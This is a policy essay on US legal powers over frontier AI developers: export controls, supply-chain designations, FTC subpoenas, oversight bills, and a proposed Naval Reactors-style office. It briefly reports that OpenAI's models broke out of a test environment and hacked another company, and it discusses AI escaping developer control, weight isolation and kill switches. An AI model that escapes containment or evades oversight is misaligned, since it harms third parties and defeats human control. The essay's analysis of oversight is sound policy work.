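Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which lets its export-control bureau tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited two legal sources. The first is 15 CFR 744.22, a regulation on exports for military intelligence purposes in countries such as Russia and China. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security (50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1)).

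Neither fits well. The regulation concerns certain countries and uses, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country and did not identify a military intelligence use. It is also unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a customer abroad asks Fable a question.

Under the export rules, giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. If Anthropic gave Fable's weights to a Canadian engineer in San Francisco, it would probably be exporting them to Canada. But a Canadian who uses Fable through a website sees only its answers. Under Commerce's rules, potential access to technology does not count as receiving it, and the department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

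Commerce could answer that a foreign laboratory can ask a model a very large number of questions and train a copy on the answers, a method called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay replies that the rules on deemed exports do not cover the version of an ordinary program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The text of the rules better supports the essay's argument, but no court had ruled on the question when the controls ended.

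Companies also have limited ways to challenge such a letter. The Export Control Reform Act exempts these decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency. A company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, and Legion Legaltech, a company other than Anthropic, sued on June 23. Members of Congress asked Commerce whether it planned to apply the control to other developers. In a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), they pointed to a provision that requires public notice and comment for general controls.

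Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

Commerce lifted the controls in two stages. In late June it allowed approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The letter granting this permission, described in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), recorded Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the two models. On June 30 Commerce withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that this followed further promises by Anthropic, including to look actively for security problems and address them.

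The export law does not let Commerce order a company to test a model or change its design. But because the department could keep the models off the market, it obtained promises on matters it had no clear power to regulate. Anthropic's customers had gone without Fable for 19 days, and a lawsuit would probably have taken longer.

### A request that OpenAI accepted

On June 26, while the controls on Anthropic were still in force, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI said that at the government's request it would first release the model to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. In July the administration approved a broad release.

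The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the request was voluntary in name only and that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank often criticizes the administration, but the sequence of events supports his argument, since OpenAI delayed a launch it wanted and waited for approval that no statute required. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid releasing a dangerous hacking tool, so its agreement does not prove that it feared receiving a letter too.

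Conner accepts that a President may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, but objects that nobody outside the administration can see the rules. An official could approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's for political reasons, without publishing a decision that the competitor could challenge.

### The Pentagon as a customer

The government can also pressure a company through its purchasing. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which Trump issued on June 5, requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. Agencies can write such requirements into contracts, and a company must accept them to get the work.

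In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic, the seller, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted on "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, as Common Dreams reported, and directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the next day.

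Two statutes let officials exclude a risky supplier. Section 3252 of title 10 covers military purchases for national security systems, and section 4713 of title 41 covers information technology more broadly. Congress wrote them mainly to guard against sabotage and spying, such as a foreign manufacturer hiding a back door in a router. The Pentagon used both against an American company it disagreed with about contract terms.

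Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

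The appeals court's reasoning could affect other companies, because any company that runs and updates its own model can influence that model. But the power covers only government purchases and the contractors who make them, so even a designated company may keep training models and selling them to private customers.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Section 101 lets the President require a company to perform contracts for national defence ahead of its other work. Section 705 lets the government demand information about industries that matter to defence.

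In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act to order developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but the revocation left the act unchanged, so a President could impose similar reporting again.

The Pentagon considered using the act more aggressively. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that officials had threatened to invoke it to make the company remove its safeguards. They chose the supply-chain designation instead.

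The act probably would not have supported the threat. An official could plausibly order Anthropic to serve the Pentagon before its commercial customers. However, the regulations for priority orders (15 CFR 700.13) let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without safeguards was a new product. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress periodically renews them.

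### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission can investigate almost any business for unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act. If an AI company claims to have strong safeguards that it does not have, the commission can treat the claim as deceptive.

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. According to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), it reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

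A company can contest these demands, but if it refuses to comply, the commission can ask a federal court to enforce them. A case can also lead to long supervision. In its 2019 privacy settlement with the commission, Facebook accepted a 20-year order with regular reviews by an outside assessor.

But the commission must connect its inquiry to a possible violation. It has no general authority to test models before release, and a company that describes a dangerous model honestly may not have deceived anyone. *Trump v. Slaughter* also made the commission less independent by letting the President fire its members at will.

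### Evaluators whom the companies invite in

The government has had some early access to models for years under agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to provide major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every leading developer or provide for public reporting of results.

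In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, access much like that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask an assessor to delay publication.

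Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. Their access is similar, but bank examiners work for the government, and a national bank cannot lawfully turn them away. No federal law requires either AI company to admit these evaluators or keep them after an unwelcome report.

### Bills that would create an evaluator

Several members of Congress want to replace some of these improvised arrangements with a statute. Three of their bills would let the government stop a model in some circumstances.

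| | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | September 2025, Senate | July 2026, House | July 2026, House |
| Lead sponsors | Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran |
| Department in charge | Energy | Commerce | Homeland Security |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day for each violation | Up to $20 million for each violation |

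The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a program for testing advanced AI models, including in classified tests. It defines advanced models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it by law.

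Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. A company that refused could not release its model. But the bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a company that cooperated could lawfully release its model even after receiving a report that it was likely to escape human control.

The testing is partly meant to help Congress decide what to do next. Within 360 days, the Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The program would also develop options for responding to AI that exceeds human abilities, "including potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

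The Hawley and Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced. The bill-tracking site Legisletter's entry, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, shows no later action as of June 2026. A separate draft from Sen. Blackburn's office has a section on an "advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program", the same name the bill uses.

U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would license the inspectors instead of the models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a private verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. Its inspectors would have a right to see unredacted records and systems and to question staff. They would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months.

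The bill would legally require companies to give inspectors much of the access that METR now has by invitation. Each company would still choose and presumably pay its inspector, which could tempt inspectors to be lenient. To counter that, the bill requires rules on conflicts of interest and lets Commerce revoke the licence of an organisation that approves unsafe models. Commerce could also order an extra assessment at any time.

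The bill's strongest power would let the Secretary of Commerce issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, its release or the company's own use of it if the Secretary found that the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The definition covers death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Unlike the June letter to Anthropic, the order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the suspension.

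A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and license the inspectors. The Secretary would appoint this official and would have to consult them before making an emergency finding, but could act against their advice. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that the Under Secretary would have a lot to do within 180 days of the bill becoming law. The post is created by a one-sentence definition that sets no qualifications or term of office.

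The bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in early September, according to the bill-tracking site LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

A bill from Representatives Lieu and Moran would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow them down or shut them off, according to the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another company.

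Other proposals would build on the work of the Commerce Department, which already has a center that tests AI models. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a similarly named Center for AI Security and Innovation in the department by statute. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, would require independent audits and security testing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*.

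The present Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then will lapse, and its supporters will have to introduce it again.

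## Which of these legal features an AI oversight office would need

An AI oversight office is a hypothetical government body with technical authority over the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Judging by what each legal feature does for Naval Reactors, a copy of the 1982 order would give the office a fairly secure place inside the government but little power over those companies.

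The legal features an AI oversight office would need depend largely on who owns the work. In a government project, a company would train AI models on government-owned computers under a management contract, much as Fluor runs Bettis and Knolls. A private developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, owns its model weights, owns or rents its computers, and sells to commercial customers.

| Feature | Main effect | In a government project | With a private developer |
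|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory charter | Protects the office | A President cannot close the office alone | Same protection, but no duties for the company unless Congress adds them |
| One head in two departments | Helps the office use its power | Joins the project to its main user | Joins existing powers, such as export controls and classified testing |
| Eight-year term and double-consent rule | Protects the director | One Secretary cannot dismiss the director | Same |
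| Technical qualification | Helps the office use its power | The director can judge the contractor's work | The director can judge whatever evidence the company supplies |
| Authority from design to disposal | Protects the office | No other office can take over a stage | Settles which official deals with the company |
| Concurrence in personnel | Helps the office use its power | Covers the contractor's key staff through the contract | No say over the company's staff |
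| Direct access | Protects the director and supplies information | Secretaries and project staff | Secretaries only |
| Power to set safety rules | Creates power if a contract or statute supports it | Binding through the contract | Advice |
| Ownership, contract and budget control | Creates power | Control of all the work | Control of what the government buys |

### Where power over companies comes from

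A contract like Fluor's could give an AI office the same control over a government project that Naval Reactors has over its laboratories. The contract would have to state plainly that the government owns the model weights. Unlike a laboratory, the weights fit on a few disks, so a contractor could take a copy when its contract ends.

An early dispute over zirconium, a metal that encloses reactor fuel, suggests how much control of a contract matters. In 1949 another division of the Atomic Energy Commission held the contracts for making it, and production was slow. According to Yang, in *Rickover's Lessons*, Rickover got permission a year later to have Bettis make the metal, and Bettis then produced it on a large scale. When the Secretary of the Navy asked Westinghouse how it had done this, the answer was "Rickover made us do it". Rickover had already held both his posts for most of the slow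 year, so the posts alone had not been enough. But this is one episode, told by an admirer, and the Bettis engineers' skill may explain part of the improvement.

The government has no comparable control over a private developer. As a customer, it can set terms for the service it buys but not for the company's other work. In March 2026 an interviewer asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's government contracts would compel it to give the Defense Department access to a future AI with human-level abilities. Mulligan said no and added, "We control which models we deploy", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

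The power to set safety rules in the 1982 order does not by itself bind companies, because the order addresses only the two Secretaries, and a Secretary cannot assign a power that the department lacks. For reactors, that power comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which lets the government set binding standards for the possession and use of nuclear material, whoever has it. No federal statute gives the government similar authority over model weights.

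An AI office with the same wording in its charter could write safety rules for a government project and put them in the contract, but a private developer without such a contract could treat the rules as advice. Of the nine features, therefore, only control through ownership, contracts and budgets binds a company without another law, and only if the company has agreed to the contract.

### Protection from other officials

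A statutory charter would stop a President from closing the office by executive order, which is how Trump ended Biden's AI order. But Congress should be careful about which definitions it writes into the statute. "Naval nuclear propulsion plants" means the same now as in 1982, while a legal definition of advanced AI based on the amount of computing could be out of date within a few years. Congress could set the director's post and powers in the statute and let the director revise the technical definitions by regulation.

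A post in two departments would help only if each department had something the other lacked, as the Navy had ships and the commission had laboratories. The Commerce Department has export controls and a center that tests AI models. The National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, runs the classified tests of the models' hacking ability. The commentator Zvi, in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, described Commerce deciding in 2026 who could use the most powerful model while it fought the intelligence agencies over who should be in charge. One person with a post in both departments could settle that dispute, but could also play one department off against the other. Yang writes that Rickover did this by citing the Navy's priorities when the commission refused him, and the commission's priorities when the Navy refused him.

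The double-consent rule would protect an AI director from a single hostile Secretary but probably not from a President, and companies with large sums at stake would take their complaints to the White House. Eight years is also a long term in this field, since ChatGPT appeared only four years ago. A director who stopped learning on taking office would be badly out of date by the end of the term.

Authority "from design to disposal" would have to cover the choice of training data, training, testing, release, later updates and the retirement of old weights. Companies keep changing models after release, so an office that dealt only with the release would soon be supervising a different product from the one it approved. Disposal is harder for AI than for reactors. Naval Reactors can follow a spent core from the ship to Idaho because it is a single object, but anyone who has a model's weights can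 copy them. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points out that once a developer publishes the weights, there is no company where a supervisor could be stationed.

Direct access to the Secretaries would let the director appeal when a less senior official tried to overrule the office. A government project's contract could also give the director access to its engineers, which would provide information as well as protection. But a private developer could refuse to let the office's staff in.

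### People who can judge the work

A law could easily require the director to have technical qualifications, but the director would also need a skilled staff, which is difficult to hire on federal pay. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* reports that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the pay limit for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times that limit.

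The Federation would avoid the limit by using a research center that the government funds and a private organization runs. It cites experts who think such centers work best when the sponsoring agency sets the goals and lets the laboratory choose the methods. Naval Reactors headquarters, by contrast, approves specifications down to the alloy in a valve. An AI office modeled on Naval Reactors could use a research center for testing, but it would still need its own engineers who could reject a company's calculations.

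The right of concurrence in personnel would be most useful for a few jobs, such as those whose holders can start a training run or copy the weights. In a government project, the contract could require the director's approval for each person in these jobs. A private developer may hire whom it likes, but Congress could require a licence for these jobs and still leave the choice of staff to the company. It already does this for civilian reactors, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses individual operators and the company chooses among them.

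### Refusing a training run in a government project

A training run is the computing, often lasting weeks or months, that produces a model's weights. In a hypothetical government project, the contractor plans to train a model that can do AI research largely on its own. The office's engineers review the plan and find that the computers for testing the model still have a route to the internet. The director refuses to approve the run until the contractor closes the route and shows that the isolation works.

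A contracting officer directs the contractor in writing to postpone the run and spend the next two months on isolation tests. The authority to do this comes from the contract's clause on technical direction and from the office's right to approve the annual work plan. The government also owns the computers, so the office could configure them to require a code from its representative before any large run starts. Rickover had similar control over shipbuilders because they needed his permission to start a new reactor.

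The contractor may object that the tests are excessive and propose a cheaper method. If the director insists, the contractor, like the laboratory company in the valve example, has to do the work, claim a higher fee or risk losing the contract. The contractor's engineers could resign and join a private company. An engineer who leaves Bettis still cannot disclose Restricted Data, but an AI engineer could take any unclassified methods to the new job.

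Suppose the contractor later makes the changes, trains the model and wants to release it to hospitals. If the director refuses, the contractor cannot release the weights because they belong to the government. It also has little reason to contest the refusal, since it earns a fee rather than sales revenue. More pressure would probably come from inside the government, for example from a health agency that wants the model and complains to one of the director's Secretaries. The director's term, charter and direct access matter in that dispute, though they were not why the contractor obeyed.

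### Refusing the same run at a private developer

If the office sends the same letter to a private developer, the developer can disagree and start the run that afternoon. That would break no contract or law, so the developer wouldn't need to sue first. The office could ask other departments to use their powers, but those powers are poorly suited to controlling a training run. Commerce can control exports, for example, but an American company that trains a model in the United States with American staff exports nothing. If the company has foreign employees, Commerce might try to bar them from handling the weights. That would slow the run, but it would be an indirect way to make the company fix its test computers.

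The government has more influence over a release, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June 2026. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* explains that delay is expensive because a developer recovers much of the cost of a leading model in the few months before competitors catch up. A company may give in to a legally doubtful order because a lawsuit would take longer than those few months. It can also negotiate, as Anthropic did, or sue and ask a judge to quickly suspend the order.

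OpenAI has proposed a federal law that would require the Commerce Department's testing center to evaluate a model before its release. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the center could not block the release, and the company could release the model if the center missed a deadline. In the example, the office would report that the model's isolation was weak, but the developer could still release the model. The report might still embarrass the company or alarm its customers and insurers.

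### What only a licensing statute could do

A licensing statute would make it unlawful to train or release certain models without permission. The developer would have to wait for an answer and show that its plan was safe, and the government would not have to prove that it was dangerous. Without such a law, the office cannot require a private developer to ask permission before training, or delay an ordinary release only because it has not finished checking the model.

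*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) suggests that developers should have to make a safety case, a documented argument that a model will be safe to release, before they begin development. The proposal is based partly on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which requires permission both to build a civilian reactor and to operate it. For AI, the first permit could cover the training run and the second the release. The paper also proposes requiring accident prevention features, including isolation from outside networks and barriers against the theft or escape of weights. Under this scheme, a developer whose test computers could reach the internet would not get the first permit.

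Requiring permission before release matters most for open-weight models. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off if the office later finds a fault, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Licensing would also cover companies that never sell to the government and so have no federal contract to lose.

Congress could fill some gaps with narrower laws that don't require licensing. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, wants developers to report confidentially every quarter on how far they have automated their own AI research, and to report material changes within four business days. Another example is the FRONTIER Act's emergency order, which would let the government stop a model in a crisis.

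Licensing would also bring lawsuits. A developer might argue that requiring a licence to publish weights restricts speech in advance, which the First Amendment rarely allows. In 1999 a federal appeals panel accepted a similar argument about encryption source code in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed its rules before the court decided the question. Licensing dangerous training runs, rather than publication, might be easier to defend.

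Congress would also have to decide what to license. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, not particular models or uses. Their argument does not depend on licensing, but it fits the way Naval Reactors works. An office that oversaw a company could examine its staff training, security and incident records between releases. The office would miss a small company that built a dangerous model cheaply, so the law might need a separate rule for dangerous abilities.

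### Federal agencies in place of the fleet

The federal agencies that deploy models, from the Pentagon to an office that uses one to sort benefit claims, would be an AI office's closest equivalent to the fleet and its crews. Because these agencies are part of the executive branch, a President could place them under the office without a licensing statute. An executive order like the 1982 one could bar an agency from using a model for important decisions until the office had approved the agency's procedures and examined the staff who supervise the model.

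The agencies would also have to report faults, as captains do. *Who Can Say No?* proposes a register of decisions covering every government programme that deploys the most advanced systems. Officials could classify an entry's contents, but not its existence. That might avoid some of the mistrust that secrecy caused at Naval Reactors.

RAND, a research organisation, describes a related model in which the government authorises AI developers for federal use. A developer would have to meet security standards before any agency could buy from it. This would give an AI office influence only over companies that want federal business.

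A ship's captain has one advantage over an agency that relies on a private company's AI model, because the Navy owns the ship's reactor. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) warns that once a private company's model is part of military work, the supplier can influence the limits on the military's use of it. The paper recommends designing military systems so that the model can be replaced. Even then, the replacement would come from another private supplier unless the government had its own model.

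The Pentagon's experience suggests that staffing would be a problem for an AI oversight office too. In 2022 it assigned one office to oversee the military's responsible use of AI. By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), a report on a GAO audit. An office of three people could not interview every operator or send examiners to every base.

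Most people who use AI do not work for the government, so some faults will appear first among private customers, who have no duty to tell the office. The developer would often hear about these faults, but Congress would have to pass a law requiring it to report them to the office.

### Double consent among several governments

Several governments could adapt the double-consent rule for a shared project, such as the US-led partnership between allied governments and companies that *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes. The design that follows is speculation.

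If the United States, Britain and Japan shared a training site in Texas, each could appoint the same person as director under its own law. A rule that all three must agree to a dismissal would protect the director far more than the naval rule does, because no President could order all three governments to agree. But one government could then block the dismissal of a careless director it liked, even if the other two wanted that person removed.

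The treaty could therefore let any two governments suspend the director while all three argued over dismissal. It could also require all three to approve a dangerous training run and let any one of them stop it. A deadlock would then leave the computers idle. This is safer if the main fear is an accident, but a government that feared falling behind a rival country might not accept it.

The site's location would also weaken the rule, because the United States would control the land, the electricity and the police. A President could also try to end the American appointment unilaterally. Britain and Japan would need some physical control of their own. The three governments could encrypt the model's weights and split the key among themselves, so that none could use the model without the others. This would fail if someone copied the weights while they were decrypted.

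### Who has asked for a Naval Reactors for AI

Two Navy officers, Lieutenant Commander Connor McLemore and Lieutenant Eric Jimenez, made the most direct proposal in War on the Rocks' *Who is the Admiral Rickover of Naval Artificial Intelligence?*, written in the late 2010s while the Defense Department was setting up its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. They wanted the Chief of Naval Operations to put one officer in charge of getting AI weapons into the fleet, with authority over the program's structure, training and choice of people. The officer would need both a technical background in AI and operational experience.

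McLemore and Jimenez noticed that Rickover had used his commission post to assign people to the program. They suggested that their officer get outside authority similarly, through a memorandum of understanding with the new center. This would have been a much weaker basis than the 1982 order, because either side can normally withdraw from such a memorandum. They also thought military personnel, rather than the companies that build AI weapons, should oversee those weapons. But they expected private companies to keep leading AI research and did not ask for power over those companies' other work.

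A second essay in War on the Rocks, from about 2020, also called for one strong figure like Rickover to unite the Navy's scattered AI offices. Its main concern was that the Navy was cutting its officers' technical education just as AI arrived. Congress later chose a committee for a related task. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) reports that the compromise text of the fiscal 2026 defence bill called for an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior Pentagon leaders to study the most advanced AI.

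In 2026 Mike Hewitt, chief executive of the nuclear energy company IP3, called for a national "Rickover Plan" for AI. *Nuclear-powered compute demands one standard, one accountable office and one national mission* (Hermann, 2026) describes it as a plan for long-term investment in computing, energy and semiconductors. Its purpose is to build infrastructure faster, which might benefit IP3's business, rather than to supervise AI developers.

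*Powering the U.S. Army of the Future* (2021), a National Academies report, comes closest to recommending that the legal model itself be copied. It suggests that the Army follow the joint Energy and Navy arrangement if it develops nuclear power for its bases. That would be much easier than copying the arrangement for AI, because the Energy Department already has the laboratories and the legal power over nuclear material.

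People who want stronger control of private AI developers have mostly looked to other regulators as models. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's former safety lead argued in October 2026 for treating AI like nuclear power plants, with redundant safeguards and slow, careful planning before each release. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses those plants, so the comparison suggests that agency as a model rather than Naval Reactors.

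One proposal with industry support would copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. A contributor to Lawfare proposed an AI version in April 2026, and Google adopted the idea in June. By July the White House was reviewing a similar plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop. According to CFR's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, companies would submit models for testing up to thirty days before release under Google's version. Participation would be voluntary at first but would later become a condition of releasing a model in the United States. It would then work much like a licence, with an industry body doing the testing.

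### The case against copying the model

Giving one director authority over AI raises a serious worry about concentrated power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, compares the President's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the power of AI company heads to release models that could harm millions of people. A single AI director would be another person with that kind of power, able to see every company's secrets and hold back one firm's product while a competitor sold its own. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes a commission instead, with members from both parties serving staggered terms.

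Rickover would have disliked a commission. Yang's *Nine Rules for Managing Humans Managing Nuclear Reactors* reprints a 1979 article in which he wrote that "shared responsibility means that no one is responsible". A commission also gives less protection from a President than it did before *Trump v. Slaughter*. A single director could work if the law required the director to publish reasons for each refusal and gave companies a fast appeal to a court. Naval Reactors has managed without such an appeal, but its contractors chose to work for the government. A company that has invested its own money in a model has a better claim to an appeal.

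Critics can also object that the office would judge its own work. In a government project it would, and Naval Reactors has the same conflict of interest. Rickover's article included a rule that an independent source should check his work, so a government project should send its safety case to reviewers outside the office. The conflict is smaller with a private developer, because the office would not be building the model.

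In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Bhardwaj argues that AI companies can learn to regulate themselves as the nuclear industry did, because an accident at one would hurt them all. Civilian reactor owners formed a self-regulatory body after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island and chose the first captain of the Nautilus to run it. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission continued to license every plant, so their experience supports self-regulation only alongside a government regulator.

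Naval Reactors has one customer, while AI companies have millions. Gibbons cites two experts who see nothing in nuclear weapons comparable to releasing such a general tool to the public. The office would not have to supervise every customer, though. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five leading developers, few enough that it thinks government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors. But refusing to release an AI model would also affect hospitals, banks and small businesses that had no part in the decision, whereas the Navy waits for a ship when the director refuses to release a reactor.

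The speed of change is harder to address. Hyperdimensional warns that a safety standard could become irrelevant within months. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* reports early signs that AI is speeding up its own development and expects existing institutions to struggle with this. The naval model has one advantage here because headquarters engineers can judge each new problem as it arises instead of waiting for a new rule. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* recommends a similar approach for AI, in which regulators monitor particular companies continuously and have broad rights to information. This could keep up with the technology only if the office had enough experts, and private developers would have to give them access.

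Private ownership is the strongest objection because it removes most of the director's practical power over contractors. The government could try to turn private work into a government project. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single national project that uses so much of the available computing power that nobody else can train a leading model. The government would then not need to license other developers, but the director would have even more power. The government would also have to compensate any company whose computers or weights it took without consent.

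A voluntary bargain would be less drastic. The same paper cites a RAND finding that companies may be unable to protect their model weights from determined foreign governments without official help. Congress could offer developers that help, along with accident indemnity like that of reactor contractors, if they agree by contract to follow the office's directions. A developer that refused could keep training and releasing models, and the office would still need a licensing statute to stop it.
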